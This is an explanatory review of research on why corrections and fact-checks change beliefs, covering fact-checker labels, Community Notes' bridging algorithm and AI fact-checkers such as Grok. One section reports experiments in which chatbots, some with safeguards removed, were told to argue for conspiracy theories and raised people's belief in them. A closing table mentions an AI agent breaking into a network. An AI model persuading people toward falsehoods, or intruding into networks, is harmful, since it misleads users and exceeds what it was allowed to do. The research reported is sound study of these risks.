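Left-wing and right-wing participants learned about as much from a newspaper on the other side as from one on their own, with no reliable difference between the two. They did distrust the other side's papers to some extent. Right-wing participants rated the reliability of *Il Giornale*, a right-leaning daily, at 6.5 out of 10, and left-wing participants rated it at 4.7. *Partisan Motivated Reasoning and Misinformation in the Media* found something similar in an American experiment with articles labelled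 CNN, Fox News or neither, where people did not judge the articles blindly by their source.

The Italian experiment was a fairly mild test of hostile sources. The message said that "*Il Giornale* and other news outlets" had cited the finding, so even a left-wing reader could assume that other papers had reported it. In the immigration example, the finding came from Bocconi University whichever newspaper the researchers named. The experiment therefore varied who reported the evidence but not who produced it. It could also reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 percentage points, nearly half the largest effect among left-wing or right-wing participants.

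After reading that legal status had halved the crime rate among immigrants, 71 per cent of participants still gave an answer that contradicted the finding. If motivated reasoning were the main cause, right-wing participants should have resisted the finding much more than left-wing ones. Bertoni and colleagues found broadly similar effects across political groups, although their estimates for each group were imprecise.

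Prior certainty probably explains some of the resistance. Nearly 10 per cent of those who saw no evidence said they were 100 per cent sure of their answers, and under Bayes' rule evidence cannot change the mind of someone who is completely certain. Other participants may have skimmed the text, or reasonably refused to change their view of a national policy because of one sentence about one study.

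### How much each explanation carries

Thaler provides the best evidence that motivated reasoning exists, and the best reason to think that it alone seldom makes people reject strong evidence. It should matter most where the evidence is ambiguous or the question involves values, as with the police chase, because a slight bias can then decide the answer. Distrust can weaken the effect of a sound check far more, as the audit example shows. The Republican course and the Italian experiment fit this view, since people in both accepted a good deal of unwelcome evidence when they had no strong reason to suspect whoever produced it.

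However, neither experiment measured people's trust in the source beforehand and compared those who trusted it with those who didn't. A better test would let people choose a verifier they trust before anyone knows the result, then count how many reject its finding when it is unwelcome. Distrust alone would poorly explain those rejections, unless the surprise of the result made people doubt the verifier they had chosen.

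The two causes can also reinforce each other. *Sorting Fact from Fiction* (2026) reports that people with more trust in institutions show weaker motivated reasoning. Cognitive ability helped people accept facts that contradicted their views, but on some topics it was associated with more motivated reasoning. The link with trust is a correlation, so trust may reduce motivated reasoning, or years of motivated reasoning may erode trust, as in the example of the newspaper with ten unwelcome reports. Someone who came to distrust election officials through motivated reasoning will discount their next audit as heavily as someone the officials deceived.

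## How much does it matter who runs the check?

If sound checks are less effective mainly because people distrust the verifier, a check should have little effect on people who distrust whoever ran it, and the same check should have more effect on them when it comes from someone they trust. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly with warnings on social media posts.

### Labels from fact-checkers people distrust

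In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults and 70 per cent of Republicans said fact-checkers tend to favour one side. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, tested whether people who distrust fact-checkers ignore their labels. They first built a measure of trust from eight questions, such as how often professional fact-checkers can be trusted to check the news fairly, and tried it on 1,000 people. Republicans trusted fact-checkers less than Democrats did, and Republicans who knew more about how news is made trusted them even less.

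They then combined 21 experiments in which 14,133 Americans each judged between 12 and 36 true and false headlines. A randomly chosen group saw fact-checker warnings like Facebook's on most of the false headlines. In ten experiments, participants said how accurate they thought each headline was, and in the other eleven they said whether they would share it.

| Participants | Fall in belief in false headlines | Fall in willingness to share them |
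|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 27.6% | 24.7% |
| Those who most distrusted fact-checkers | 12.9% | 16.7% |

The percentages are relative to people who saw no warnings. If average belief in a false headline were 40 out of 100, the warning would lower it to about 29 overall and about 35 among the most distrustful. Warnings therefore still lowered belief among the most distrustful, but by roughly half as much, and Martel and Rand found no sign of backfire. Rand has received gifts from Meta and Google for other work, and Meta used labels of this kind.

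*Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024), a brief on the study from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, lists several possible reasons why a warning would work on someone who distrusts its source. The experiments did not test any of them directly.

People may worry that sharing something visibly labelled false will hurt their reputation. This fits the finding that distrust of fact-checkers made less difference to the labels' effect on sharing than to their effect on belief. In an earlier version of the analysis, from the 2023 thesis *Are Fact-checks Effective Even for Those Who Distrust Fact-checkers?*, Martel found no evidence that trust changed the effect on sharing. But concern for reputation can't easily explain why people also rated the headlines as less accurate, since nobody else saw those ratings.

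Survey answers about trust in fact-checkers at least partly reflect real attitudes, because people's trust scores predicted whether they chose to see warnings in a later task and how much the warnings changed their beliefs. Some Republicans probably still overstate their distrust, because they have heard their leaders attack fact-checkers and want to side with them.

A third possibility is that a warning makes people look harder at a headline and notice its faults themselves. If so, it should hardly matter whose name is on the warning. Other experiments have tested this prediction.

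The explanation that needs the fewest extra assumptions is that people distrust how fact-checkers choose their targets more than they distrust their findings. Both the Pew survey and the example question above ask about fairness. Suppose a fact-checker never labels a true headline but ignores most false ones that help Democrats. A Republican could reasonably call this unfair, yet each label would still be conclusive. Even a reader who suspects some labels are wrong should move. Take someone who is 40 per cent sure of a headline, and a fact-checker who labels half of all false headlines. If the reader thinks the fact-checker also labels one true headline in 20, a warning should lower belief to 6 per cent. If the reader suspects it is one in four, belief should still fall to 25 per cent. (The numbers are invented.)

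Survey participants may also have trusted the researchers not to show them false warnings, even if they distrusted fact-checkers. Evidence from real platforms would settle that, but the existing evidence is weak. *Fact-checking works* (Maldita.es, 2024) cites a figure from Meta that at least 53 per cent of European users who are about to share a post decide not to when they see a fact-checker's warning. Maldita.es is itself a fact-checking organisation, and the figure has no comparison group, though some of those users would have stopped at any message that interrupted them.

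### The same warning from different sources

In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, Horne (2024) varied who was credited with warnings on false posts. In May 2023, 2,049 American users of Facebook or Twitter each rated how much they trusted the information in eight posts, half of them false. One group saw no warnings. The others saw warnings on the false posts, credited to fact-checkers, other users, the platform or an AI tool.

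| Source named in the warning | Fall in trust in false posts, everyone (scale from −1 to +1) | Effect among people who distrust news organisations (d) |
|---|---|---|
| AI tool | 0.144 | 0.47 |
| Fact-checkers | 0.121 | 0.21 |
| Other users | 0.111 | 0.20 |
| The platform | 0.100 | Not distinguishable from zero |

Warnings from every source lowered trust in false posts. The most and least effective sources differed by only 0.044 points, and the differences between sources could be due to chance once Horne corrected for the number of comparisons. Across the whole sample, the presence of a warning affected trust more than its source did.

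The source of the warning did matter to people who distrusted news organisations. A warning from the platform had no reliable effect on them, which counts against the idea that any warning works simply by making people look harder. They responded most to the AI tool, which the next section discusses. These results are less certain than the overall result because they come from smaller groups within a sample that leaned young and liberal. Conservatives and liberals did not differ reliably in their responses.

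Warnings from other users had no clear effect on sharing, though participants were unwilling to share most posts to begin with. The sources ranked differently in earlier experiments. In one by Yaqub and colleagues, which Horne cites, fact-checkers discouraged sharing the most and AI the least.

People's opinions of labels don't match the labels' effects, either. infoDOCKET's *Journalistic interventions matter* (2024) summarises a survey in which Americans considered fact-checkers' labels more effective than those from algorithms or other users. Republicans considered every kind of label less effective than Democrats did.

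Opinions about who should decide also depend on what they decide. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, asked Americans about decisions to remove or keep posts. Participants saw expert panels as more legitimate than algorithms or juries of users, but whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who made it. *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation*, an experiment with about 600 TikTok users in Indonesia and Pakistan, likewise found that agreement with the outcome raised perceived legitimacy most consistently. A platform that changes its verifier may therefore gain less approval than it hopes, because people will also judge the new verifier by its decisions. Similarly, Democrats came to distrust outside election auditors after Republican politicians hired some.

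### Speaking against one's own side

A verifier can be persuasive because the finding goes against their interests. Suppose a Trump supporter thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the 2020 election was honest. A Democratic official would call it honest with probability 0.95 if it was and 0.9 if it was not, so the official's statement should raise the supporter's belief only to 31 per cent. A Republican judge might reject the fraud claims with probability 0.8 if the election was honest but only 0.1 if it was not, so the judge's rejection should raise it to 77 per cent. These numbers are also invented, but they show why the same conclusion can change belief much more when it comes from one speaker than from another.

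The actual effect is smaller. *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that tested messages against fraud claims in the United States just before the November 2022 elections, with roughly 3,800 people. One group read about Republican judges and officials who had rejected Trump's claims. Another read an advance warning about false claims, with security facts from the responsible federal agency, and a third read something non-political.

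| Share who said Biden definitely or probably won in 2020 | Non-political text | Republicans rejecting fraud claims | Warning and security facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 71.8% | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| Republicans | 32.5% | 43.8% | 38.5% |

An 11-point gain among Republicans is large for a short text, but most Republicans still did not say that Biden had won. A Trump supporter can decide that a Republican judge who rules against Trump is no longer really on his side, much as flat-Earth followers called Campanella a shill. The effects of the Republican sources were mostly undetectable by December, although any decline was not statistically significant.

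In February 2023 the researchers repeated the design in Brazil, where supporters of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, had stormed Congress a few weeks earlier. Some participants read statements by Bolsonaro's allies that the 2022 election was legitimate. Among the third of participants who liked Bolsonaro most, 28.5 per cent of those who read these statements were confident in the election, compared with 28.2 per cent of those who read facts about election security from Brazil's electoral court and 20.0 per cent of those who read a non-political text. Across the whole sample, the facts changed beliefs about how common fraud was, but the allies' statements did not.

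It is hard to argue that people mainly needed a friendlier messenger, because the security facts came from government bodies and worked at least as well overall as messages from friendlier sources. People who suspect the government of fraud should distrust those bodies. In a third experiment, the facts alone improved five of six measures of election confidence and belief in fraud. With a warning about false claims added, they did not reliably improve any of the six. Carey and colleagues suggest that the warning may have reminded Republicans of fact-checkers.

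The experiments can't isolate the effect of speaking against interest, because no participants read the same denials from Democrats. The Republican texts also contained information that some readers may not have known, such as that courts had rejected the claims.

### How Community Notes chooses a note

Another way around distrust is to have many people do the checking. On X, formerly Twitter, users write and rate Community Notes, which the platform began testing in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its professional fact-checking programme in the United States with a similar system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, using X's published algorithm. The new system launched in April. TikTok later added user-written notes too, but kept its fact-checkers.

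A simple vote would let the larger side win. X's "bridging" algorithm instead looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, who worked at Twitter, describe the original version:

1. Contributors rate a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The software ignores notes with fewer than five ratings and people who have made fewer than ten.
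2. It places each rater and each note on a line from their ratings alone, without knowing anyone's party. Raters who judge the same notes alike end up close together.
3. It gives each note a helpfulness score, using the formula below.
4. A note provisionally counts as helpful if its score is at least 0.40.
5. The software drops raters whose early ratings matched these provisional results less than 66 per cent of the time, and authors with a poor record. This removes about half of all raters.
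6. It recalculates every score without them, and X shows the notes that still reach 0.40.

The formula treats each rating as a sum:

**predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)**

The last term is positive if the rater and the note are on the same side of the line, and negative if they are on opposite sides. The software finds the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings, with a penalty on large values that is five times as heavy for leniency and helpfulness as for positions. The calculation therefore attributes approval to a note's helpfulness only where a shared viewpoint can't explain it.

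Suppose the overall average is 0.5, no rater is unusually lenient, and every rater is at either +1 or −1. Ignoring the penalties, three invented notes would score as follows.

| Note | Found helpful by raters at +1 | Found helpful by raters at −1 | Share of all ratings | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 90% | 0 |
| B | 500 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 70% | 0.20 |
| C | 475 of 500 | 465 of 500 | 94% | 0.44 |

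In this simple case, the score is the average of the two sides' approval rates minus 0.5, so note A gains nothing from having 900 supporters on one side. Only note C appears. Twitter's earlier rule, which required 84 per cent of ratings to be helpful, would also have published note A. X has since added more models and conditions that use the same idea.

In a survey experiment in December 2021, Twitter users who saw a note chosen by bridging were 41 per cent less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than users who saw no note. Notes chosen by the old rule, a simple vote, reduced agreement by 22 per cent. But Wojcik and colleagues used this survey to pick the best of several algorithms, which tends to overstate the winner's effect. In a fresh survey in April 2022, notes chosen by bridging reduced agreement by about 26 per cent, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans.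 Bridging may therefore change belief only slightly more than a simple vote does. Its advantage was clearer in how many people found the notes helpful, at about 10 percentage points among Republicans and 3 among Democrats.

On the platform itself, people who randomly saw notes were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or retweet the posts.

### Is it the crowd or the explanation?

Unlike a fact-checker's label, a community note is written by ordinary users and gives reasons. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) tested these two differences separately. They showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts, half of them misleading. One group saw no checks. On every misleading post, the other groups saw either an unexplained flag from expert fact-checkers, an unexplained flag from the community, or a real community note explaining what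 was wrong.

| Check on misleading posts | Trust in the check (0 to 100) | Gain in recognising misleading posts (points) | Gain in discernment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert flag | 59 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Community flag | 57 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Community note | 63 | 9.6 | 6.4 |

People trusted the community's flag slightly less than the experts', so the extra trust in community notes must have come from their explanations rather than from the community label. Supporters of both Biden and Trump trusted the notes more than the flags, though notes helped Trump supporters less when the post suited their own politics. People who said they rarely rely on fact-checks, whom a platform would most like to win over, trusted the notes no more than expert flags.

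Discernment was 0.3 points higher with notes than with expert flags, but the difference could be due to chance. Flags also increased belief in unchecked posts (the implied truth effect) more than notes did. All the unchecked posts in this experiment were true, so that effect helped discernment more than it would on a real feed.

Drolsbach and colleagues did not test explanations written by experts. If people trust community notes because they give reasons, a fact-checker's label that gave its reasons might be trusted as much or more.

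This also helps to reconcile their result with *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths* (Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 21 studies from 2022 to 2025. The review concludes that people generally trust professional fact-checkers more, while community systems are faster and cover more posts. It rates the impact of both as moderate. The conclusion about trust is a broad judgement, because three researchers agreed on each rating by discussion and 13 of the studies concern Community Notes. One study in the review compared the two kinds of check directly and found no significant difference in how much they reduced misinformation.

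Brandtzaeg and colleagues recommend that users find and annotate posts and that professionals review the most important ones. This kind of combination already exists to some extent. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) cites research showing that contributors often use professional fact-checks as sources. But Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, cite a study across languages that found this reliance is still limited. Solovev and Pröllochs (2025), in *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks*, found that the odds of a rater calling a note helpful were 2.33 times as high if the note linked to an outside source. Links to strongly biased sources, on either side, made notes less helpful. If contributors do depend on professional fact-checks, a platform that stops paying for them could weaken its own notes.

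### Where agreement is hard to reach

When notes need agreement to be published, the ones people can't agree on are left out. De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) examined a year of X's data, up to March 2025, in *The trust-consensus paradox*, a report from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism. They reviewed the 25 proposed notes with the most votes and judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and within X's standards. X had published two of those 11. The unpublished ones included notes on posts claiming that Democrats stole the 2020 election. About half of the published notes they classified were on lighter subjects such as entertainment. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) also reports that more polarising posts appear less likely to get a note that wins agreement.

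The notes that do appear are often late. The median note appeared 15.6 hours after the post, by which time most people who would see the post already had. Of 50 widely shared false posts about two hurricanes in 2024, five received a visible note, after a median of 46 hours.

People who write misleading posts can also organize votes against the notes. One influencer asked more than 100,000 followers to vote down a note on a claim that Hurricane Milton was man-made. "Unhelpful" ratings surged within an hour, and the note disappeared.

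de la Fuente and colleagues suspect that the system earns trust partly by avoiding these disputes, and that trust might fall if X published more notes on them. Nobody has tested this, but it would fit the experiments in which people judged a process by whether they agreed with its decisions. A professional fact-checker can rule on election fraud whether or not both sides approve, and pays for it in distrust.

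The software places people on a single line, which may add to the problem. Andreou and Sirivianos rebuilt the basic model from 212.9 million ratings, using data from June 2026, and added a second dimension. The first dimension corresponded to left and right. They interpret the second, which was largely independent of politics, as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided people by politics, X had published 71.5 per cent of those that also divided people least on the second dimension, but only 11.7 per cent of those that divided them most.

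Adding the second dimension did not raise the helpfulness scores of these stalled notes, and some may simply be worse notes. X would have to decide whether to count agreement between people who trust institutions and people who don't as a bridge, as it now does with agreement between left and right. If it did, a note that both groups found helpful could appear even if all its supporters had the same politics. But a vaccine note that only people who trust health agencies found helpful would still go unpublished.

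## Does a check by an AI system change beliefs as a human check does?

Community Notes often appear after most readers have seen a post, but a chatbot can answer in about a minute. Users of X can tag Grok, the platform's own AI chatbot, or its rival Perplexity under a post and ask "is this true?" They made more than 1.5 million such requests in English between February and September 2025 (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026, *@Grok Is This True?*).

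In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) compared Grok with Community Notes on 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about in January and February 2026. Grok's median answer took 59 seconds. Only 3.3 per cent of the posts had a community note on display months later, and the median note had appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Grok also confirms true claims, whereas X displays only notes that call a post misleading. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it called 51.4 per cent true.

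### How good the verdicts are

In the latest version of Renault and colleagues' study, which covers 188 posts, Grok gave the same verdict as a professional fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3 per cent). Because the professionals disagreed so often, Grok was not necessarily wrong when its verdict differed from theirs. But when Grok and Perplexity both rated a post, one called it true and the other false 13.6 per cent of the time, and in those cases at least one of them must have been wrong.

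Breaking news is harder to check. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), based on about 130,000 posts, found Grok's checks inaccurate and contradictory. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that in this year's Middle East conflict, Grok sometimes missed manipulated images and sometimes gave accurate answers that cited professional fact-checkers.

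Chatbots often depend on professional fact-checkers. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already rated. Even models that could search the web needed selected evidence to be reliable. The test was strict because the models had to choose among PolitiFact's six ratings, so a model could understand a claim correctly and still pick the neighbouring rating.

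### Chatbots that lean left or right

People may reject an accurate verdict if they dislike the chatbot's politics. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested this with 705 Americans and two chatbots. Both used GPT-5.1 and searched the live web. The left-leaning bot drew on outlets such as *The Guardian* and MSNBC, and the right-leaning one on outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. Each bot also had hidden instructions to express its side's principles. Every answer had to begin with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, and cite a fact-checking organisation if possible.

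Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines, half of them true, on a five-point scale. They then questioned a bot about each headline and rated their trust in the headline again. In the first experiment, 412 people used a left-leaning bot for four headlines and a right-leaning bot for the other four. In the second, 293 people chose which bot to use, and 88.8 per cent of liberals chose the left-leaning bot while 64.2 per cent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

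| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, bot said true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False, bot said false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True, bot said false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, bot said true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| True, bot said unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, bot said unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones, even when the bot leaned the other way politically. Most participants recognised which way each bot leaned, but a bot's perceived leaning affected trust only in true headlines that were politically distant from the participant. A bot that also seemed politically distant raised trust in those headlines less than one that seemed moderate.

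People also followed wrong verdicts. This can be reasonable, because the bots labelled between 80 and 91 per cent of headlines correctly and someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell which verdicts are wrong. Trust moved somewhat less after wrong verdicts than after right ones, perhaps because some people knew better or noticed a weak explanation. An "unverifiable" verdict can also be a reason to doubt a headline, since a web search usually turns up reports of a real event.

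Nobody in these experiments rated the headlines twice without using a bot, so some of the change may come from participants taking a second look or guessing what the researchers wanted.

The size of a change in belief is a poor guide to the quality of the check. In the first experiment, correct verdicts widened the gap between trust in true and false headlines by 1.71 points (0.93 + 0.78), and wrong ones narrowed it by 1.41 points (0.96 + 0.45). If a bot always says true or false, is right equally often on both kinds of headline, and gets the same reactions however often it errs, it would widen the gap as long as it was right more than about 45% of the time.

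| Share of verdicts that are right | Average movement per headline | Change in discernment |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.84 | +1.40 |
| 70% | 0.81 | +0.77 |
| 50% | 0.78 | +0.15 |
| 30% | 0.75 | −0.47 |

A bot that guessed at random would change trust almost as much as a very accurate one, but would hardly help people tell true headlines from false ones. People might learn to ignore a bot that was often wrong, but only if they found out about its mistakes.

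### Does it matter that the checker is an AI?

*Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three experiments with 3,978 people. Some read fact-checks attributed to humans, and others read fact-checks described as AI-assisted. The fact-checks improved discernment even when readers were told that AI was involved.

An earlier experiment with real ChatGPT output had a worse result. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed people 40 political headlines with ChatGPT's fact-checks, human fact-checks or none. The human fact-checks helped people tell true headlines from false ones, but ChatGPT's did not. ChatGPT recognised only 15 per cent of the true headlines as true, and its fact-checks lowered belief in the true headlines it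 wrongly called false. He and colleagues suspect that their own bots did better partly because the bots could search the web. The quality of the check probably mattered more than whether a human or an AI made it.

An AI may even have an advantage with some readers, as it did among people who distrusted news organisations in Horne's experiment with warning labels. He and his colleagues suggest that people tend to see machines as objective. That advantage may shrink as chatbots acquire political reputations.

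*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans who held a view that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a short conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to change their mind with truthful arguments. Some first read that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed towards the other party, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

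Agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale without a warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28 per cent less, after the strongest warning. That warning also cut the share of people who abandoned their view entirely from 34.4 to 22.1 per cent. People who read the warning wrote more and argued more, which DiGiuseppe and Robison think fits motivated reasoning. But learning that an adviser is biased also gives people an honest reason to question its arguments.

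Renault and colleagues found a similar political effect in a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. But Democrats and Republicans responded differently when they knew that a check came from Grok, though not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

These results are compatible with the weak effect of politics that He and colleagues found. Their participants had to infer a bot's leaning from its sources, whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants read an explicit warning, and Grok already had a reputation. The tasks also differed, and people change their minds about a headline more easily than they give up a view they already hold. Even after the strongest warning, ChatGPT kept 72 per cent of its effect.

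### What a stated accuracy rate changes

An AI checker could try to overcome distrust by publishing how often it is right. Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026), in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, showed people a false report that falling gun ownership had brought violent crime in Kentucky to a 50-year low. An automated fact-checker then stated that gun ownership had not changed. In a first study, 302 people guessed in advance how accurate such a system would be. Their guesses averaged 70 per cent and ranged from 0 to 100.

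In the main experiment, 1,072 people saw the correction and then read that the system was either 67 or 97 per cent accurate. Those who read 97 per cent believed the false claim 0.51 points less than the others on a seven-point scale (d of about 0.27). In both groups, supporters of gun control, whose views the claim suited, still believed it more than opponents did, but the higher accuracy figure weakened this link. Each one-point increase in support for gun control, on a seven-point scale, went with 0.43 points more belief in the 67 per cent group and 0.28 in the 97 per cent group.

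This could be motivated reasoning, with people using a mediocre accuracy figure as an excuse to dismiss an unwelcome result. Bayes' rule predicts the same pattern without any motive. Suppose a supporter of gun control thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the claim is true, and an opponent thinks there is a 20 per cent chance. If a system with 67 per cent accuracy calls the claim false, the supporter should end up at 66 per cent and the opponent at 11. If the accuracy is 97 per cent, they should end up at 11 and 1 per cent. The gap between them starts at 60 points and shrinks to 55 in the first case and 10 in the second. (The starting beliefs are invented, and the system is equally accurate on true and false claims.)

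Telling participants that the system was 97 per cent accurate, rather than 67 per cent, weakened the link between prior views and belief by only about a third, much less than this example suggests it should. Participants may not have believed the higher figure. They rated the system's reliability at 4.99 out of 7 when told 97 per cent and 4.53 when told 67 per cent. People have to take a claim of high accuracy on trust, and participants who trusted AI less were influenced more by their prior views.

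Amaddio and colleagues do not say whether motives or ordinary reasoning caused the pattern. They tested only one claim, which suited only one side. Everyone saw the correction, so its effect can't be measured from this experiment.

### Do people look at the evidence?

Readers who doubt an AI's accuracy can look at its evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, half of them wrong. With each verdict, participants saw a certainty score and two documents they could open with a click. Sixty-four per cent opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In earlier studies that linked to evidence on other websites, people clicked only 10 to 28 per cent of the time.

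Participants could accept the AI's verdict or ask for more research. They accepted 73.4 per cent of the right verdicts and 35.7 per cent of the wrong ones. Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents helped.

People may rely on an AI system's explanation in place of some of the evidence. Among people who saw only the verdict and the score, 83 per cent opened every document, compared with 55 to 57 per cent of those who also saw a written explanation. People who trusted the system more relied more on its explanations and less on the documents. The researchers had left out the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign of quality.

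The participants were also unusually attentive, because the researchers paid them to assess claims and gave them up to five minutes for each. Someone scrolling through X has less reason to check an answer and often has no source to open. Only 30.4 per cent of the Grok answers that Wack and Warren examined named a source or gave a link, while another 59.8 per cent referred vaguely to reports or searches.

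### AI-written Community Notes

Since late 2025, X has let developers connect AI programs that write Community Notes. X labels these notes as AI-written, and human contributors rate them under the same rules as other notes. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4 per cent of the total, in the seven months to March 2026. X displayed 18.0 per cent of them, compared with 8.9 per cent of human notes. Most notes of both kinds never got enough ratings for a decision. Among those that did, X displayed 88.8 per cent of AI notes and 68.5 per cent of human ones.

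That comparison favours the AI writers because they can write notes only on posts they consider misleading, while 17.6 per cent of human notes say that a post is not misleading, and X never displays those. Excluding those notes would raise the human rate from 8.9 to about 10.8 per cent. AI writers also choose among posts that users have already flagged, and it may be easier to write successful notes about those posts.

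Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, avoided much of this problem by comparing 1,614 notes from an AI writer they built, published between November 2025 and January 2026, with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Here X displayed a larger share of the human notes (18.0 per cent) than of the AI notes (13.1 per cent).

Timing explains at least part of the difference. Where a post had both kinds of note, 66 per cent of the human notes were written before the AI's. The AI notes therefore collected fewer ratings, a median of 22 against 51 for human notes, and X's algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. Individual raters preferred the AI notes. People in the political centre rated them about 10 points out of 100 higher than human notes, and the advantage was smaller among people on the right. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every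 note on a post, the AI notes also had a slightly higher helpfulness score on X's scale, 0.21 against 0.18.

The AI did especially well on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources exist, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. Raters said its notes were less biased and better sourced. The AI notes in R Street's data often cited human sources such as Reuters, the BBC and Snopes. Neither study measured whether readers believed a post less after seeing an AI note. A note that raters of different politics find helpful can also still be wrong.

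### Persuasion without verification

The best-known evidence that AI can correct false beliefs is a 2024 study in *Science* by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, in which talking to an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about a fifth on average. The effect had not faded two months later, whereas the effect of a fact-check usually shrinks by more than half within two weeks. The AI could answer each person's own reasons for believing the theory, which a published fact-check can't do.

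But the researchers had told the AI which side to argue. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the AI is told to argue for a conspiracy theory instead. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with the AI. The AI argued against the theory with some participants and for it with others. An automated check classed about nine in ten of the theories as false.

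| AI system | Change when it argued against the theory | Change when it argued for it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o, as released | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate information | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

The AI raised belief in conspiracy theories about as well as it lowered it, except when the researchers told it to be accurate. The size of the change in belief therefore did not distinguish honest conversations from dishonest ones. Participants also had trouble telling them apart. In the first two experiments, they rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as better and more informative, although ratings across all four experiments slightly favoured the AI that argued against the theories.

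Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its ability to promote the theories by about two-thirds, partly because it sometimes argued against them. Without that instruction, GPT-5.2 usually argued against a theory even when told to argue for it, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Developers can therefore build a chatbot that favours the truth, but users can't tell from a conversation whether a chatbot does.

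Checking each sentence would not fully solve the problem, because the AI could mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. Most of what it said in favour of the theories was accurate, and even the most accurate quarter of these conversations raised belief by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment.

The truth had some advantages. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard arguments for it. In the fourth, people became much less willing to post in support of a theory after the AI argued against it, but at most slightly more willing after the AI argued for it. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe.

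After the first experiment, the AI also rebutted its own false claims in a second conversation with the participants it had misled. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. The AI had now changed their belief in both directions within one session, though they had better reason to follow it the second time, because the researchers had told them that the first conversation was misleading.

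## What does this imply for disputes about the risks of AI?

People disagree about how fast AI is improving, how well companies control their systems and whether those systems could one day cause a catastrophe. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind hold much of the evidence on the first two questions. Outsiders can test a model on sale, but usually not one a company keeps to itself, and they can't see how much of the company's research is now done by AI.

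Companies have reasons to slant this evidence in either direction. Rapid progress attracts investors, but it can also bring regulation or trigger a company's own safety rules. Outside evaluators need the companies' cooperation, so people who worry about AI may suspect them of being too lenient. People who think the risks are exaggerated may suspect the same evaluators of looking for danger.

### What a record can settle

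Some claims about AI concern things that have already happened, and a record can bear on them directly. Others are forecasts.

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | What a sound check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A model passed 80 per cent of a test | The test, the answers and the marking | Whether the test measures anything important |
| An AI agent broke into a network | System logs | Whether it would do so again |
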